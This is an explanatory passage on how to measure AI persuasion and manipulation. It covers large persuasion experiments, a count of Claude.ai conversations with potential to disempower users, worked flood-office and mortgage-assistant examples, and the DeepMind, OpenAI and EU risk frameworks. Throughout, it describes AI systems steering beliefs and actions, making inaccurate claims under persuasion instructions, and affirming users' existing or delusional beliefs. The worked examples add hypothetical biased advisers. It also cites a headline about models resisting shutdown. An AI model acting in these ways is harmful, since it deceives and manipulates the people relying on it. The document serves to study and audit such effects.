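Facebook's message didn't argue for a side, but in several recent experiments researchers gave an AI a position to argue for, as in the tests of goal-directed persuasion described earlier. These experiments therefore measure how well an AI can steer people when someone uses it for that purpose.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across versions of the experiment, moved people by 9.4 points. The team estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions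 would move people by 15.9 points, and people who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

Model size mattered less than what developers did with the model. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. Using information about the participant added only 0.4. The team also improved a small open model by generating at least 12 candidate replies each time and sending the one that a second program predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need the largest model to persuade people on this scale.

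The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. This instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. Automated checks rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate under it, compared with 78% under the others.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three used the same 0 to 100 scale for ten British policy questions, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

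| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 survey workers, chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

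The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words instead of 294. Its effect fell by only about 30%, from roughly 13.8 points to 9.7, even though it wrote four-fifths fewer words. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false claims.

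In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

How much an AI changes people's attitudes may be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 participants. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. It rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first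 experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.5.

Other results from the same experiments also suggest that changing attitudes is separate from changing behavior. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. An adviser could therefore leave a country's opinions almost unchanged and still affect who acts on them. This means an auditor can't estimate the change in signatures or votes by multiplying the change in agreement by a fixed number.

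### Multiplying a rate by a volume

These experiments measure the average effect on people who all had the same sort of conversation. Some harms may instead fall on a few people in ordinary use, and for those, counting the bad cases makes more sense.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They call a person disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mainly counted conversations with the *potential* for this, such as one in which the AI confirms a delusion. The method has four steps:

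1. A small model discards conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rates each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential.
3. The number of severe cases, divided by all 1.5 million conversations, gives a rate.
4. The rate, multiplied by an assumed 100 million conversations a day, gives a daily total.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
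|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Signs that a user had taken on distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues give the first two totals, and the same multiplication gives the others. The total of 76,000 is less precise than it looks. The sample is large enough to make chance errors small, but mistakes by the rating model could matter much more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would add 50,000 false cases a day. Other errors make the totals too low. The first filter misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. For that reason the researchers regard the last two rates as lower bounds.

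The rate also depends on what people ask about. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software. If more users asked about relationships, the overall rate would rise without any change in the model. Users also gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to others, so training a model on user approval might raise the rate by accident.

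This kind of count has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure influence. The AI most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and some of them would have kept those beliefs anyway, so the 76,000 is not a count of changed beliefs.

### Why the laboratory figures may not carry over

The researchers paid participants in the persuasion experiments. In the study against expert humans, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. If an AI moves the people who talk to it by 12.9 points and 1% of voters talk to it, the electorate moves by 0.13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by their co-author Ben Tappin, which found that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade.

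The objection is weaker for an adviser that people choose to consult, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. But those chatbots usually aren't trying to persuade anyone, and the experiments that found large effects used systems instructed to persuade paid participants. None of these experiments measures a persuasive system in wide everyday use.

Effects also fade. In the 19-model study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study against expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The extra donations had disappeared by the time participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

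These figures don't fit a constant rate of fading, though they come from different models and participants. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but the later study found about a seventh left after five to ten. Most of the effect seems to disappear quickly, while a small part lasts. The immediate figure is the relevant one for a vote the next morning, while the figure for a vote next year is closer to 2 points. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the part that lasts.

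Rival messages can partly cancel each other out. Suppose each voter talks to one campaign's chatbot, each chatbot moves people 10 points toward its own side, and one campaign reaches 60% of voters while the other reaches 40%. The average then moves by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. Many individual opinions have still changed, which matters if the concern is the effect on each person rather than who wins. An AI can also replace persuasion that would have happened anyway. If it replaces a professional canvasser, its 5.9-point lead over the canvasser is a better estimate of the change it makes than its full effect.

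Opposing influences cancel out only if they reach the same people with similar force. If most people use the same AI adviser, nothing in the conversation counters its bias. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the models, the companies that build them can affect the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

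Research on political messages also gives reason for doubt. In a 2020 paper based on 59 randomised experiments, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck conclude that the effects of political advertising are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". *On or off topic?*, an article about targeted political advertisements, cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's finding that campaign communication has very little effect on election results, and sometimes none that researchers can observe. One explanation it gives is that voters have heard so many arguments by election day that one more has little effect.

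The 19-model study gives some support to this view. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no conversation, moved people by about 7 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive, but that is not enough to explain why the effects in the experiments were so much larger than those of campaigns, which are tiny. Much of the difference probably comes from the experimental conditions. Participants judged policies rather than well-known candidates, were paid to take part, and gave their second rating minutes later.

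Even a large change in what people see can leave their opinions unchanged. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 American users during the 2020 election. Researchers cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. This is good evidence against assuming that content must change people's views because it reaches millions of them. However, the experiment changed the mix of sources and did not test the effect of favoring one conclusion.

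### When a small average effect matters

Sharma and colleagues argue that even low rates affect many people when a system is used as widely as a chatbot. Sceptics about campaigns reply that a tiny effect on voters usually does not change the result of an election. Both can be right, because the first claim is about how many people are affected and the second is about who wins.

If each person's outcome is separate, as with wrong advice about taking a painkiller with alcohol, the effects add up, so a thousand times as many users means a thousand times as much harm. The harm to those affected can be serious even when the average across all users is small.

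A small shift in votes changes who wins an election only when the result is very close. Suppose forecasters expect a tie but are typically wrong about the margin by 3 points. An AI that shifts the margin by 0.1 points would then change the winner about 1.3% of the time. If forecasters expect one side to win by 9 points, the same shift would change the winner in about one in 7,000 elections. If the AI leaned the same way in 100 close elections, it would change about one result on average, and a study of any single election would almost certainly miss that change.

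An average shift also doesn't show how the effect is distributed, just as an average weight of advice doesn't. A shift of 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean that everyone moved by 0.1, or that one person in 1,000 moved from 0 to 100. Reporting both the average and the share of people who changed their decision would distinguish these cases.

The sceptics' best argument is that multiplying a small effect by millions of users multiplies its uncertainty too. Suppose an experiment finds that an AI raises some behaviour by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. Across 100 million users, the estimate becomes 100,000 more people showing the behaviour, with an interval from 100,000 fewer to 300,000 more. If half of people would show the behaviour anyway, an experiment needs about 500,000 people in each group to achieve even this much precision.

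The operator of a popular chatbot could find enough users to detect a small effect. It could slant the answers given to randomly chosen users and compare what they did with what the others did. An experiment that large would also change real decisions, as Facebook's 2010 voter turnout experiment did.

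## A full assessment of two systems, step by step

### System A: one office, 40 questions a year

Forty times a year, when the river runs high, the flood office asks its AI whether to evacuate the town. Each time, the chance of a flood is 10%, so the town averages four floods a year. Each evacuation costs 5 million, and a flood costs 100 million if the town has not been evacuated. Without the AI, the office would evacuate every time and spend 200 million a year.

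An assessor starts with five figures:

1. **Bits per answer.** Two possible replies carry at most one bit, provided that the system sends them in a fixed format at a fixed time and can't refuse.
2. **Bits per year.** Forty answers carry at most 40 bits, enough to spell out eight random letters.
3. **Steering range.** The best and worst replies differ by 14 million per question if the office always obeys, or 560 million a year.
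4. **Uptake.** Last year the AI replied "stay" 36 times, and the office stayed on 32 of those occasions, or 89%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 96%. The "evacuate" replies don't help, because the office would have evacuated anyway.
5. **Checks before action.** A duty engineer compares every "stay" with gauges upstream. In 30 drills with a deliberately wrong "stay", she caught the mistake in time in 24, or 80%. The plausible range is 63% to 90%.

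The 560 million figure is for an AI that is wrong every time, which the staff would soon notice. An AI that always replies "stay" is harder to spot, because it is right nine times out of ten. Its answers have zero entropy because they never vary. With 4 floods in an average year, an uptake of 0.89, and an engineer who misses 0.2 of the mistakes, it leads the office to leave people in the town for 4 × 0.89 × 0.2 = 0.71 floods a year.

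| Adviser | Average yearly cost with the engineer (millions) | Without her (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Always right | 40 | 40 |
| Always replies "stay" | 108 | 378 |

Giving the AI more bits doesn't change this table. With 1,024 possible replies instead of two, the office could still only evacuate or stay.

The result can reverse depending on how much a flood would cost. Suppose surveyors can only narrow the cost of a flood in a full town to between 60 million and 300 million. At 60 million, the AI that always replies "stay" saves the office 121 million a year compared with having no adviser, because it prevents needless evacuations. At 300 million, it costs the office an extra 50 million a year. It breaks even at about 230 million.

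A clean record would be weak evidence of which kind of adviser the office has. With the engineer on duty, the AI that always replies "stay" has a 49% chance of getting through a year without a flood hitting a full town. But she would overturn about three of its replies in an average year, so the office should log those.

### System B: 100 million users, one question each

A public assistant has 100 million users, and each year 2% of them ask it whether to choose a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage. Its answers tilt towards fixed rates. If the tilt changes the choice of 5% of the 2 million people who ask, it affects 100,000 people; if it changes the choice of 0.5%, it affects 10,000. If each of them ends up with the wrong mortgage, and that costs their household 300 a year, the yearly loss is 30 million in the first case and 3 million in the second.

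This calculation does not use the number of bits in the answer. A 500-word answer carries between 2,300 and 14,000 bits, depending on how they are counted, and at that length the M-times-p bound gives no limit. Cutting the answer to the single word "fixed" would remove nearly all the bits but might not reduce the effect.

Pragmatic information measures the effect on people's choices, but it is awkward to add up because it isn't proportional to the number of people affected. If half of those who ask would have chosen a fixed rate anyway, a shift to 55% counts as 0.007 bits per person and a shift to 50.5% counts as 0.00007. The second shift affects a tenth as many people but has a hundredth of the bits.

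The operator knows how many users it has and, from a sample of conversations, estimates that 1% to 3% of them ask about mortgages. The yearly loss per household is between 150 and 600, depending on interest rates. The *switching rate*, the share of askers whose choice the tilt changes, is between 0.5% and 5%, but this range is close to a guess because published experiments don't settle it. Telling a chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, while a chatbot with no such instruction made no detectable difference to donations.

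With every factor at its low end, the yearly loss is 0.75 million, and with every factor at its high end it is 90 million. All three are unlikely to be at the same end at once if they are unrelated. A common shortcut for combining them has four steps:

1. Divide the high end of each range by the low end. Here the ratios are 3 for the share who ask, 10 for the switching rate and 4 for the loss per household.
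2. Take the logarithm of each ratio and square it. In base 10, the squares are 0.23, 1 and 0.36.
3. Add the squares, which gives 1.59, and take the square root, which gives 1.26.
4. Raise 10 to that power. The combined range has a ratio of about 18 between its ends instead of 120.

Centring the combined range on the geometric midpoints of the individual ranges gives a yearly loss of between about 2 million and 35 million. The switching rate contributes 63% of the sum of squares. Knowing it exactly would reduce the ratio between the top and bottom of the combined range from 18 to 6, while an exact count of the people who ask about mortgages would only reduce it to 15.

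To measure the switching rate, the operator could give randomly chosen people a balanced answer and later compare the mortgages they took with everyone else's. Comparing signed mortgages rather than stated intentions would capture the effect of any checks, such as a broker who talks the customer out of switching. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a switching rate of 5% takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting 0.5% takes about 157,000 per group, and the two groups together would be about a sixth of everyone who asks in a year.

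### Reporting the result

A single total for either system would leave out most of what a reader needs to know, so the table lists what else a report should include.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No adviser, and an adviser that is always right | The same assistant without the tilt |
| Range for each factor | Flood damage 60 to 300 million; uptake 75% to 96%; mistakes caught 63% to 90% | Share who ask 1% to 3%; switching rate 0.5% to 5%; loss 150 to 600 |
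| Proved | At most 40 bits a year | The tilt can't change more choices than there are people asking |
| Estimated | Every factor in the row of ranges, and the 10% chance of a flood | Every factor in the row of ranges |
| Evidence that would change the result | Flood damage above 230 million, or an engineer who catches fewer than 53% of mistakes | A randomised trial of the switching rate |

The baseline can change the sign of the result. The AI that always replies "stay" costs the flood office 68 million a year compared with an adviser that is always right, but saves it 92 million compared with no adviser. To compare System B with no assistant, we would need to consider where people would have gone for advice instead. If they would have asked a broker who earns commission by selling fixed rates, the tilted assistant might be an improvement.

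A report should give the conditions of a proof next to the number it proves. For example, the 40-bit limit fails if the flood office's AI can delay its replies. The 14 million steering range is calculated exactly, but from an estimated flood risk and estimated costs, so it belongs with the estimates. Some proved limits are too loose to be useful. The M-times-p bound for the flood office is 10%, which is the chance of a flood, so it rules out nothing.

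Before collecting evidence, the assessor should say what would change the conclusion. Suppose the operator of System B promises to retrain the assistant if the tilt changes more than 40,000 choices a year, which is 2% of those who ask. A trial with 5,000 people in each group measures the switching rate to within about 2 percentage points. If the trial found 1%, the true rate could still be 3%, and the operator wouldn't know whether it had to retrain the assistant. To measure the rate to within half a point, the trial would need about 77,000 people in each group.

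Drills have a similar weakness, because an engineer who knows she is in a drill may check more carefully than she would at 4 a.m. The office can use the 53% threshold to see how much worse she could do in practice before an AI that always replies "stay" did more harm than having no adviser.

### What Google DeepMind measures

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to calling for these figures. It sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. One level, which the company calls exploratory, covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

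The company tests models as they approach a level and sets an alert threshold a little below it. When it added manipulation to the framework in September 2025, a representative said that its new tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The experiments on policy, investments and food supplements described earlier are part of that work. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they measured low-stakes changes. Judging whether a model could cause severe harm requires extrapolating from those changes, and the framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe".

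The level also covers only misuse, where someone uses a model to manipulate other people. If nobody intended the tilt in System B, the level doesn't cover it, however many households it affects. Google DeepMind counts the added risk of releasing a model as probably low if similarly capable public models have few protections. If four popular assistants shared the same tilt, each developer could therefore argue that its own product made little difference.

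Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Why OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI graded from low to critical in the first version of its framework. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and does not require OpenAI to measure persuasion.

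A risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to put right. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions.

Neither worked example would meet this standard. Even with every factor at its high end, System B's loss of 90 million a year is less than a thousandth of the threshold, and it builds up gradually. The flood office's worst night costs 100 million, which is also far too small. The severity criterion is reasonable for deciding which dangers should stop a release, but it leaves out harm made up of many small losses.

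OpenAI handles persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and it investigates misuse. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, was recently updated to say that models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully meet this standard. These rules describe good conduct, but an auditor would still have to measure whether the models change people's choices.

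Some critics objected when OpenAI dropped the category. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do.

### What the EU code asks for

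The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

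Companies that sign must always assess four risks, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among them. For each risk, a company has to:

1. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents.
3. Test the model.
4. Model the risk and estimate its size.
5. Keep monitoring after release.

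The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it has defined and justified itself. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds protections and starts again.

An assessment of System B would fit these steps well. The scenario is a tilt in mortgage advice, the tests include a trial of the switching rate, and monitoring after release could show how many people ask. But the company sets the tiers, so it could decide that a loss of 30 million a year is too small to matter. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques, for example, applies only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Under that definition, the size of the effect matters more than the wording of the answers.

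The table compares what the two frameworks that cover manipulation require.

| Measurement | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in an answer | Not required | Not required |
| Change in beliefs or behaviour | Part of the definition of the level | Part of testing the model for manipulation |
| Stakes | "Severe scale" | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| Reach | Can count in the assessment once a model reaches the level | Wider user access can trigger new tests |
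| Ranges for estimates | Not required | Allowed for forecasts of when a model will reach a higher risk tier |

Both documents, like OpenAI's, are for companies that develop general-purpose models. The result for System A depends on the cost of a flood and the share of mistakes that the engineer catches. The flood office would have to measure both itself, and none of the three frameworks calls for this.
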